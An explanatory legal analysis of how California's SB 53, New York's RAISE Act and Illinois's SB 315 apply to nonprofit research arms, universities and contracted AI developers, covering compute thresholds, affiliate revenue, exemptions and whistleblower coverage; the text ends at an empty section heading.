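# Do AI safety laws cover nonprofit research arms and contracted developers?

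## Who an AI safety law binds, and how an organisation can fall outside it

AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, publish part of their plans, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois passed a third law in 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems and includes duties for the developers of large general-purpose models.

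Each of these laws has to specify who owes the duty. That is simple when one company designs, trains and sells a model, but much AI work is divided among organisations. Companies fund university labs, nonprofits assemble training data and sometimes build whole models, and outside firms train or test models for a fee. Legislators may or may not have had in mind a research arm (a nonprofit, university lab or other research body that builds models for or with a company) or a contracted developer (a separate firm or institution that a company pays to do some or all of a model's building or training).

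### The duties

Illinois has the longest list of duties among the states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and traces much of the text to California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, covers two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

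Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, with details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has happened. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (roughly, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). They must summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models in-house. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that DLA Piper (2026) found in no other US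 AI law as of July 2026.

The penalty clause covers fewer developers than the duties do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that fails to file a required incident report breaks the law but does not face that fine.

### Legal persons, groups and control

All these duties apply to a "person", which in law means anything that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, including human beings, companies, associations and universities. If forty people from a company, a university and a charity build a model together, the project is not a person unless they set up a legal body for it, so a regulator has to establish which of the participants owe the duty. A university lab is usually not a separate person from its university.

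The Illinois law's definition of a person includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could perhaps treat a company and a nonprofit that train a model together as one person. No court has ruled on this, since the law is not yet in force.

In a corporate group, the parent and each subsidiary are separate legal persons, and a parent is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts. If a revenue threshold measured one company at a time, a group could easily avoid it by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. Legislators address this by counting affiliates' revenue together. The Illinois General Assembly defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. California's company law has used nearly the same words for corporations since 1975 (LegalFix, *CA Corp Code § 150*, 2019).

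The Illinois definitions do not define control. This hardly matters in an ordinary corporate group, where whoever holds most of the voting shares elects the board that runs the company. A minority shareholder can also have control if an agreement lets it appoint most of the directors. US securities rules also count the power to direct an entity's management by contract or any other means. Other legislators have set an ownership threshold instead. In Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), the campaign-finance rules treat an entity as "majority owned" above 50 percent, for the purpose of combining its political contributions with others. A numerical threshold gives more certainty but encourages owners to stay just below it, for example at 49 percent.

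Affiliate rules fit nonprofits awkwardly because nonprofits have no shares. A nonprofit may charge fees, pay good salaries and run a surplus, but it may not distribute the surplus to owners. Whoever can appoint and remove most of the board controls it. If the sitting directors choose their own successors, no outsider has that power, even if a single company supplies the entire budget. On this reading, the nonprofit is not the company's affiliate, and the company's revenue does not count towards the nonprofit's size. A regulator might argue that a funder with a veto over the research plan controls the nonprofit by contract, and whether that argument succeeds would depend on the funding agreement. A nonprofit can also control a group of companies.

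### Employees, contractors and grantees

When a company's employees train a model, the law treats their work as the company's own. A contractor is an independent person or organisation that promises a result for payment and uses its own staff and methods to deliver it. A grantee promises less. It accepts money for a stated purpose and accounts for the spending, but usually chooses its own methods and keeps the right to publish. In practice the categories overlap, since a "research grant" with deadlines, deliverables and an exclusive licence for the funder is a contract in most important respects.

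The phrase "initiates the training" covers a company that orders a training run from a contractor. The contractor has presumably trained the model as well, so both may owe the duties. The phrase applies less clearly to grants. A company that funds a lab's general research for a year, and learns afterwards that the lab trained a large model, can hardly be said to have initiated the training.

The whistleblower section of the Illinois law protects a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A self-employed tester who does the same work on the same model is not an employee, and the staff of an outside testing firm are employed by that firm, so on the natural reading the section protects neither against the developer. The law does reach much of a contractor's work indirectly, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls,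 including the senior staff responsible for how its contractors carry out the rules.

### Four ways of choosing who is bound

Legislators use four tests, usually in combination, to decide who an AI safety law binds: what an organisation did, how big it is, what kind of body it is, and what the work is for.

The conduct test in the US laws covers an organisation only if it trains a model or initiates the training. A nonprofit could collect and filter the training text, design the training method, and hand both to a company that runs the computers. It would have no duties under these laws, even though its choices may do more than anything else to determine what dangerous knowledge ends up in the model. The EU's test instead covers the "provider", who develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name.

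Laws can measure a developer's size by revenue or by spending. An independent institute might receive $60 million a year in grants and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on donated computing time. In Illinois it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would file the short report and any incident reports but would not need a framework or an audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would add a spending measure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors, gives the threshold for the bill's heavier duties as more than $50 million in revenue plus at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Donated computing might not count as spending either, because the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), measures amounts "paid or incurred".

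A status exemption depends on what kind of organisation the developer is. The clearest example is New York's exemption for accredited colleges and universities, though it covers them only while they do academic research. A charity that trained an identical model would not qualify. Illinois has no university exemption, but its list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies are not persons under the Act. A state university could try to argue that it is exempt for this reason, but a private university could not.

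A purpose exemption depends on what an activity is for, regardless of who carries it out. The EU, for example, excludes models made solely for scientific research. A law can also build purpose into a definition. In Illinois, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party primarily to research, develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore give a finished model to a university lab under a two-year research agreement without owing a transparency report, even if dozens of outsiders used the model. It would still have to report incidents, because that duty does not depend on deployment.

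An organisation's location is much less likely to put it outside these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

### Counting training compute

The figure of 10^26 operations is the gate through which a developer enters the US laws. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication that a chip performs during training. Engineers usually estimate the total with a short formula:

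operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another four. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.)

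A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion training tokens (10^13) gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

That is 60 times 10^23, the level at which the European Commission's guidance begins to treat a model as general-purpose. It is a little over half of 10^25, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about one seventeenth of 10^26, the US line. To cross the US line, the developer would need to train the same model on about 17 times as much data, or train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run. Illinois also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), so a model can cross the line after its first run has ended.

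Running 10^26 operations would cost roughly $110 million, assuming a chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That is about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for three months. These are round assumptions and real prices vary, but few university departments have a budget close to that. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the threshold in 2026 and reported projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

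### The case for exempting research, and the case against

Academic freedom is the oldest ground for exempting research. If a scholar must file documents with a state agency before releasing a model, the state is regulating her publications, which universities have long resisted in other fields. The burden of compliance is a more practical objection. A company with a compliance department can manage a framework, quarterly summaries and an annual audit, but these requirements might stop a lab of eight doctoral students from doing the work at all. California's legislators had a related worry about small firms. Their findings in the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

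Defenders of exemptions can add that universities train small models and so create little of the danger these laws address. The public also benefits from outside researchers, who find flaws that developers miss or prefer not to publicise. Rules that drive these researchers away from large models leave the companies to check themselves.

Small scale is a weaker reason for an academic exemption than it seems. Under a law that applies only from 10^26 operations, a lab that trains small models needs no exemption, because it never meets the conduct test. The exemption matters only to a university with roughly $110 million of computing, which a government or a company will generally have paid for. If a company pays, the exemption covers exactly the kind of partnership that critics worry about. The same California findings also state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,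 may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

Critics fear that companies will avoid the law deliberately. A company could pay a university to train a model, lend its own engineers to the lab, take an exclusive licence to the result, and leave any filing to the university, which has no duty to file. The risk to the public would be the same as if the company had trained the model itself, and possibly greater if the university guards the model less well against theft. Critics also worry that a partnership acting in good faith may grow for scientific reasons, with data from one member, computing from another and staff from a third, until nobody in it is clearly the developer. This seems the more likely way for a safety duty to end up binding no one, because it takes no planning.

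The effect of exempting a university depends largely on whether its company partner is still bound. If the company initiated the training, it is a frontier developer itself and keeps its duties. If the university conceived the project and the company only paid for it, the exemption may leave no one with duties under the law. There is no record yet of how often either case would arise, because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

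## California's SB 53 and the revenue of affiliates

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Legislators elsewhere have borrowed its definitions, so even small choices of wording in it matter outside California.

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 the legislature passed the first, SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a very large model and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned a working group of academics and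 policy experts, and SB 53 follows the group's report in relying mostly on disclosure.

### The definitions, clause by clause

Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model must be a foundation model, which is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A university lab could therefore train a model only on protein sequences, using any amount of computing, and probably stay outside the Act.

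A foundation model counts as a frontier model at 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. The total includes the original training run and any later modification that "the developer applies" to an earlier model.

A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. The wording about intent covers developers whose training runs are still under way. Several of the hard cases about contractors and partnerships depend on the condition about using the computing power, which is easy to overlook.

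SB 53's $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer also matches the one in Illinois, and it is the only rule in the Act that mentions affiliates. A regulator therefore adds the affiliates' revenue to the developer's but is not instructed to add their computing power, and the duties stay with the entity that trained the model. If a company with $2 billion in sales sets up a nonprofit research arm, appoints its board, and has it train a frontier model, the nonprofit is a large frontier developer and must publish a frontier AI framework. The company has no duties merely because it controls the nonprofit, although it may have its own if it initiated the training. If the nonprofit breaks the rules, the attorney general's claim is against the nonprofit.

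### Duties in the two tiers

The duties resemble those in Illinois, with a slower clock for incidents and a lower ceiling on fines.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it yearly, and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Release of a model | Publish seven basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
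| Safety incidents | Report to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| In-house use | None | Send the Office a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
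| Staff who raise concerns | Do not silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller developer is exempt from the fines, as it would be in Illinois, but an employee whom it punishes for reporting a danger can sue. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal fees among the remedies.

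The lighter tier came late in the drafting. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a version that placed every duty on anyone who had trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, so a nonprofit would have had the same duties as the richest company. To avoid burdening small startups, the committee secured a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that the AI company Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million and smaller developers had their own short list of duties, as the committee recorded in a second analysis (2025).

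Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill's coverage should depend on the risk of the model instead of the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with very capable models. Some of the groups' members are large companies with an obvious interest in having smaller rivals face the same requirements. The governor's working group, which did not have that interest, had made the same argument and had advised against general thresholds based on the developer's type of organisation.

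### Nonprofits, universities and public bodies

SB 53 has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or research, unlike New York's RAISE Act, which exempts accredited colleges. What SB 53 requires of a research arm depends on the arm's income, so the law affects research arms unevenly.

An independent nonprofit lab will usually fall into the lighter tier, so it can use its model in-house without sending the state a risk summary. The Act does not define gross revenues. Charities in the United States report grants and donations as revenue on their tax returns, so a $600 million gift would probably put a lab in the heavier tier for the following year, and it could drop out again after that. Donated computing time does not count as revenue on those returns. If a regulator took the same approach, a lab could receive $200 million worth of computing time from a company and remain in the lighter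 tier.

SB 1047 would have treated that lab differently. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model, regardless of the developer's income, if its training took more than 10^26 operations and would have cost over $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Donated machines counted at the market price.

A university lab may fall into the heavier tier. The lab is usually legally part of its university, so the whole institution's revenue counts, including tuition and often a hospital system. Many research universities take in well over $500 million a year. Any of them that trained a frontier model would owe the full set of duties, while an independent institute doing the same work with the same funder would not. The working group foresaw a similar problem when it warned that size thresholds could catch big companies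 from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers public universities, because its chapter on frontier models does not define "person", and California courts have sometimes declined to read that word as including public agencies. The University of California registered its support for the bill and stood to gain from CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the Act proposes to place within the university if possible. Lending machines to researchers would not by itself make the university a frontier developer, because it would not be training a model or initiating its training.

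There is little sign so far that any nonprofit or public body has passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. Neither is a university, a public agency or an independent nonprofit, although a nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. The list may be incomplete because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training totals. Google and Anthropic are not on it, presumably because they had not published theirs. A government laboratory or a well-funded institute could also have passed the threshold without being listed.

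OpenAI is probably not the only large frontier developer once affiliates' revenue is counted. The Institute for Law & AI treated it as the only one and described the test as the developer's own annual revenue. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X's sales are well above $500 million a year. If X is an affiliate, as common ownership suggests, xAI is a large frontier developer too.

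### Client and contractor

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue pays a nonprofit institute to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company chooses the model's size, purpose and delivery date. The institute's engineers do the work on machines the institute rents.

The institute is a frontier developer because it trained the model and used the computing power. Its tier depends partly on the contract price. The computing alone costs about $220 million, at roughly $110 million per 10^26 operations, and the institute would receive that money as revenue. A single contract for more than about 4.5 × 10^26 operations would push its revenue over $500 million. If the company rented the machines itself and paid the institute only for its engineers, the institute would have much less revenue for the same work.

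Whether the company is also a frontier developer depends on the meaning of "initiated". In ordinary English, a client that orders a training run initiates it. But the word may only mean that a developer has begun a run and not yet finished it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September analysis, paraphrased the definition as covering a person who has trained or "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to enough computing. On that reading, the clause concerns timing, and a client that never uses the computers itself may fall outside it. The definition's condition that the person has "used" the computing, or intends to, supports the same reading.

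There are decent arguments that SB 53 binds the client. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. SB 1047 had defined a developer as the person that "performs the initial training", and legislators may have replaced that phrase with a broader one to cover more than whoever runs the training. A company that designs the project and pays for every chip-hour also "uses" the computing in an ordinary sense of the word. A court would probably accept this where the company directs the work closely, but the argument is much weaker for a company that buys a finished model.

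If SB 53 binds only the institute, the public learns very little. The institute would publish its seven facts when it delivered the model for the company to use. It might not have to publish even those, because under SB 53 a developer does not deploy a model by handing it over mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it. The company could then finish the model with modest further training and release it to millions of people without being a frontier developer. This is the most serious gap in SB 53 for contracted work, but it exists only if "initiated" is read narrowly.

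SB 1047 had two provisions that would have helped here, though it defined "developer" more narrowly. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record who a customer was, how it paid and where the money came from, and to assess whether it meant to train a covered model. A regulator could have used those records to find the company behind a contractor's training run. The bill would also have required courts to ignore corporate formalities and hold affiliated entities jointly liable if the group had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to limit or avoid liability, and if the structure would have frustrated recovery. SB 53 has no such anti-avoidance clause, but the one in SB 1047 covered only affiliated entities, so it would not have reached an independent university or institute.

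Where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. A nonprofit that trains a model for a federal agency might therefore have fewer duties than one that trains the same model for a company, depending on the contract's terms.

### Splitting the computing between two organisations

The words "the developer applies" are hard to apply when two organisations build a model in stages. Suppose a university lab trains a foundation model with 8 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $88 million, and a company then fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25, for about $44 million. The finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, although neither organisation exceeded it alone.

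One way to count computing is by model. The original run then counts no matter who carried it out, and "the developer applies" limits only which modifications to add. The company's finished model is a frontier model on this reading, but that alone does not make the company a frontier developer, because it has used only 4 × 10^25 operations itself. A court would also have to credit it with the lab's computing. It could do so on the ground that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run in the total.

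The alternative is to count only the operations that each organisation performed itself. The lab would then be at 80 percent of the threshold and the company at 40 percent, so neither would have any duties.

The result changes if the lab always intended to complete both stages and hired the company to carry out the second. In that case, the lab initiated the training of a model on which it meant to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it could be a frontier developer from the start. A regulator would look for evidence of that plan in budgets and emails.

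| How to count | Lab | Company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By model | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | The company, if a court credits it with the lab's run |
| By developer | 0.8 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 | Nobody |
| As one plan led by the lab | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 | The lab |

Counting computing power by developer seems to fit the words better, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to what "the person" has used. Making the lab and the company affiliates would not combine their computing power, since affiliates share only revenue. A corporate group could in principle train a model in one subsidiary and fine-tune it in another, but this would be risky because a parent that planned both stages would look very much like the person who initiated the training.

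Fairness is another argument for counting separately, since the lab may have published its model for anyone to download and have no idea that the company exists. The trade groups asked legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such sentence. SB 1047 had partly addressed this problem by making anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, a developer in their own right. That rule would not clearly have applied to the company in this example, because the lab's model was too small for the bill to cover. If the lab had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, both the lab and the company would have been developers.

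### Contractors as whistleblowers

SB 53 leaves out the whistleblower protection for contractors that was in SB 1047. SB 1047 defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It also barred a developer's contractors from retaliating against their own staff for reporting to the state, and it let those staff use the developer's anonymous reporting channel.

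The early drafts of SB 53 kept much of this. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify for whistleblower protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July draft would also have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risk. A university lab that tested a model for a developer could have taken its concerns to the attorney general despite a confidentiality clause.

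Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections in the final amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, and noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) would have no protection. The enacted section protects only "covered employees", as the Illinois law does. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a legal violation, but that law also excludes contractors.

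The trade groups thought that the general law was enough and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion. They also considered a "specific and substantial danger" too subjective a test in research, where specialists often disagree about risks. The Institute for Law & AI partly answers these objections by noting that new AI risks often break no law, so a statute that protects only reports of illegality misses many of them. It adds that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The people best placed to notice a danger may therefore lack protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the limits on which employees qualify, but welcomes the duty to post notices of their rights.

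Some contractors may qualify for protection as employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a person who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. Greenberg Traurig points to California's broad definition of an employee and its rules on joint employers, and advises AI developers to consider making their contractors adopt compliant practices. The reasoning behind this cautious advice helps contractors whose daily work is directed by the developer much more than it helps researchers on a university's payroll. Even for a protected employee, the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a document.

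### The yearly review of the definitions

Legislators expected the definitions in SB 53 to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review how the Act defines a frontier model and the two tiers of developer, and recommend any updates it thinks necessary. The legislature would have to pass any change. The July draft of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation, but covering less wealthy developers would still have required a new law.

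The department's instructions give it some room to address the problems of research arms. It must aim the top tier at "well-resourced" frontier developers, which could include a nonprofit with little revenue and a great deal of donated computing. It must prefer definitions that outsiders can check and that let people know before training whether the law will cover them. The split-compute example meets neither standard, because the lab cannot know what the company will do later and outsiders cannot see either total. The department must also hear from academics and the open-source community. Its list of terms does not include "affiliate" or "deploy".

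### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) keeps the two tiers of California's SB 53 and also has no exemption for research bodies, but some of its wording comes from the vetoed SB 1047.

The most useful borrowed rule for joint projects, which SB 53 lacks, lets a group "acting in concert" count as a person. In the split-compute example, an Illinois court might treat the lab and the company as one person with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations if they had planned the two stages together. If the company had only downloaded the lab's model, they would not have acted in concert.

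Illinois's law gives more room to research on finished models than California's, whose exception from deployment covers only developing and evaluating a model. In California, a company that gave a finished model to a university for basic research on how such models work would have to either publish its transparency report first or argue that the research counts as evaluation.

California considered and dropped annual audits like those Illinois will require from 2028. Amendments agreed in July 2025 would have required audits under SB 53 from 2030, but the September amendments removed them. Illinois's requirement that auditors examine how a developer supervises its contractors comes from SB 1047, in almost the same terms.

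## New York's RAISE Act and its exemption for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the only one of the three state laws that names universities. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-funded research computing project, for all its activities. Otherwise it covers nearly the same developers as SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Apart from the university exemption, the one difference in scope noted in Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) is that the New York law applies only to models with some presence in the state.

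### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 law

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and both houses passed it in June 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version they passed, put every duty on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The bill valued computing at average market prices for cloud services, so a company could not lower the figure by using its own cheaper machines. It is less clear whether donated machines counted, because the definition also referred to a cost "incurred".

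The definition of "large developer" exempted accredited colleges and universities, in any state, to the extent that they were doing academic research. The next sentence of the definition covered transfers. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. Both provisions were already in the sponsors' first draft, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025.

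Without the transfer clause, a company could have avoided all of the act's duties by having a university train a model under the exemption, buying the model outright and then releasing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not want to sign the bill as it stood. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. A New York governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). In her memorandum, Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier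 AI Developers* (2026). The legislature finished passing the amendments on 11 March 2026 and she signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The rewrite replaced the computing-cost test with SB 53's revenue test. The sponsors had wanted to keep the cost test because many AI developers raise billions from investors but earn little. The change also helps independent research arms. A nonprofit that spent $200 million in donations on a training run would have had every duty under the June 2025 bill, but would usually have only the lighter duties under the enacted law.

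### What legislators dropped

The enacted law dropped the transfer clause, although at least one legal summary suggests it remains. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, states that universities keep their exemption only if they do not later transfer intellectual property rights to commercial entities. However, the amending act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it. Neither the new definitions, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), nor the exemption, in New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), mentions a transfer of rights.

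Jones Walker published its summary on 2 January 2026, four days before legislators introduced the amendments, and seems to have combined the agreed revenue threshold with older text. The summary also lists annual audits and a ban on retaliation against employees, both of which legislators had removed before passing the bill. It also slightly misdescribes the old clause, which moved the duties to the buyer without ending the university's exemption.

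New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The office therefore learns when a developer that already files sells a model, but the sale places no duties on the buyer. An exempt university has no statement to renew. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A nonprofit has no owners, so a company that appoints a nonprofit's board would not appear on the nonprofit's list.

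Legislators also dropped distilled models from the definition of a frontier model. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which can give the smaller model similar abilities with far less computing. The June 2025 bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The enacted definition includes only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so MultiState is right that the law doesn't cover distilled models, and Jones Walker's summary is wrong that it still does.

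A company could therefore take a frontier model that a university trained under the exemption and distil it into a product using, say, 10^25 operations, for about $11 million. The product would not count as a frontier model. It would have counted as one under the June 2025 bill, but the company would have had duties only if it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total or had bought all the rights to the original. A newcomer with a licence would have had no duties under either version.

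The original bill would have protected employees and contractors who reported safety risks, but the sponsors removed this protection before the June vote. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought the state's labour law already covered most of the same conduct. That law has protected independent contractors since 2022, so a self-employed tester in New York has a protection that SB 53 does not give.

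### The words of the exemption

The enacted exemption applies to "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are engaging in "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". A university therefore has to meet conditions on both its status and the purpose of its work.

"To the extent" means that the exemption applies to each activity separately. Suppose a university trains a frontier model to study how it learns, and later sells access to the public. Only the training is exempt. If thieves copied the model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) and used them to injure someone, the university would have to report the theft within 72 hours if the weights came from the commercial service, but probably not if they came from the research computers.

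The Act does not define "academic research". A court would probably look at who chose the question, whether the researchers could publish their results, and whether the funder had an exclusive right to the model. Some common practices are hard to classify, such as putting a model's weights online for anyone to download, which both publishes research and distributes a model to the public.

The words "regarding artificial intelligence models" were not in the June 2025 bill. Read strictly, they cover research about AI but not research that uses AI, so a chemistry department that trained a general-purpose model to plan its experiments might not qualify for the exemption. But almost anyone who trains a frontier model learns something about such models, and a court might accept that as enough. The Department of Financial Services could settle some of these questions by making rules under the Act,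 but it could not put duties on work that the statute exempts.

The word "accredited" excludes independent nonprofit labs. An accredited institution is one that a recognised outside agency has judged to meet educational standards, and a lab that awards no degrees is unlikely to be accredited. The legislative findings do not explain the choice. One good reason for it is that accreditation takes a long time and is easy to check, whereas a company can set up a nonprofit in a few weeks. But an independent lab may publish as openly as any university, and its work may be just as useful to outsiders checking the companies' claims.

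The exemption would make little practical difference to a small nonprofit, because it has only the lighter duties and the attorney general cannot fine it for neglecting them. It matters much more to a large university, whose revenue would otherwise put it in the heavier tier. Some universities run their sponsored research through a separate legal body. The Research Foundation for the State University of New York, for example, is a nonprofit corporation that administers the university's grants but is not itself a college or university.

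The words "in New York state" were also new in 2026. The Act's findings open with praise for the state's universities, which suggests that legislators had local institutions in mind. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a Connecticut university that trained a frontier model and used it only in Connecticut would have no duties under the Act. If it let New Yorkers use the model online, it would have duties that a New York university might not have for the same research. It could argue that this difference breaks the constitutional rule against state discrimination in interstate commerce. In 1997 the US Supreme Court used that rule to strike down a Maine tax exemption that disadvantaged charities serving mostly people from other states.

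### Empire AI's unlimited exemption

New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) defines the Empire AI consortium as the not-for-profit corporation that builds and manages the Empire AI research institute. The institute is a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo. The consortium's founding members included several New York universities and the Simons Foundation, a private charity. The state's 2025 budget provided $90 million in capital grants.

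This exemption does not include the words "to the extent" or mention research. If the consortium trained a frontier model for a paying company, the consortium would have no duties under the Act, while a university that did the same work would probably lose its exemption for it. The exemption covers only the consortium and the institute, so a member university still has to show that it is doing academic research. The Simons Foundation, whose Flatiron Institute does scientific computing in Manhattan, has no exemption of its own. A company that trained a model on Empire AI's machines would be subject to the usual rules for frontier developers.

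In R Street Institute's May 2025 letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, opponents of the bill asked why legislators would exempt any model if models were inherently dangerous. They said the bill exempted Empire AI, but the text passed in June does not name it, so their objection fits the enacted law better than that bill. Legislators could reply that the state owns Empire AI and can impose safety rules on it directly. However, the Act does not make the exemption conditional on such rules, and it does not even require Empire AI to report incidents, which would be a small burden.

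Empire AI's exemption is also relevant to whether the act covers public universities at all. New York defines a "person" with the same list as Illinois, and that list may leave out state bodies. If it clearly did, legislators would not have needed to exempt a state-owned institute. A court might conclude from the exemption that they thought some public bodies could be persons.

### A model that passes from a university to a company

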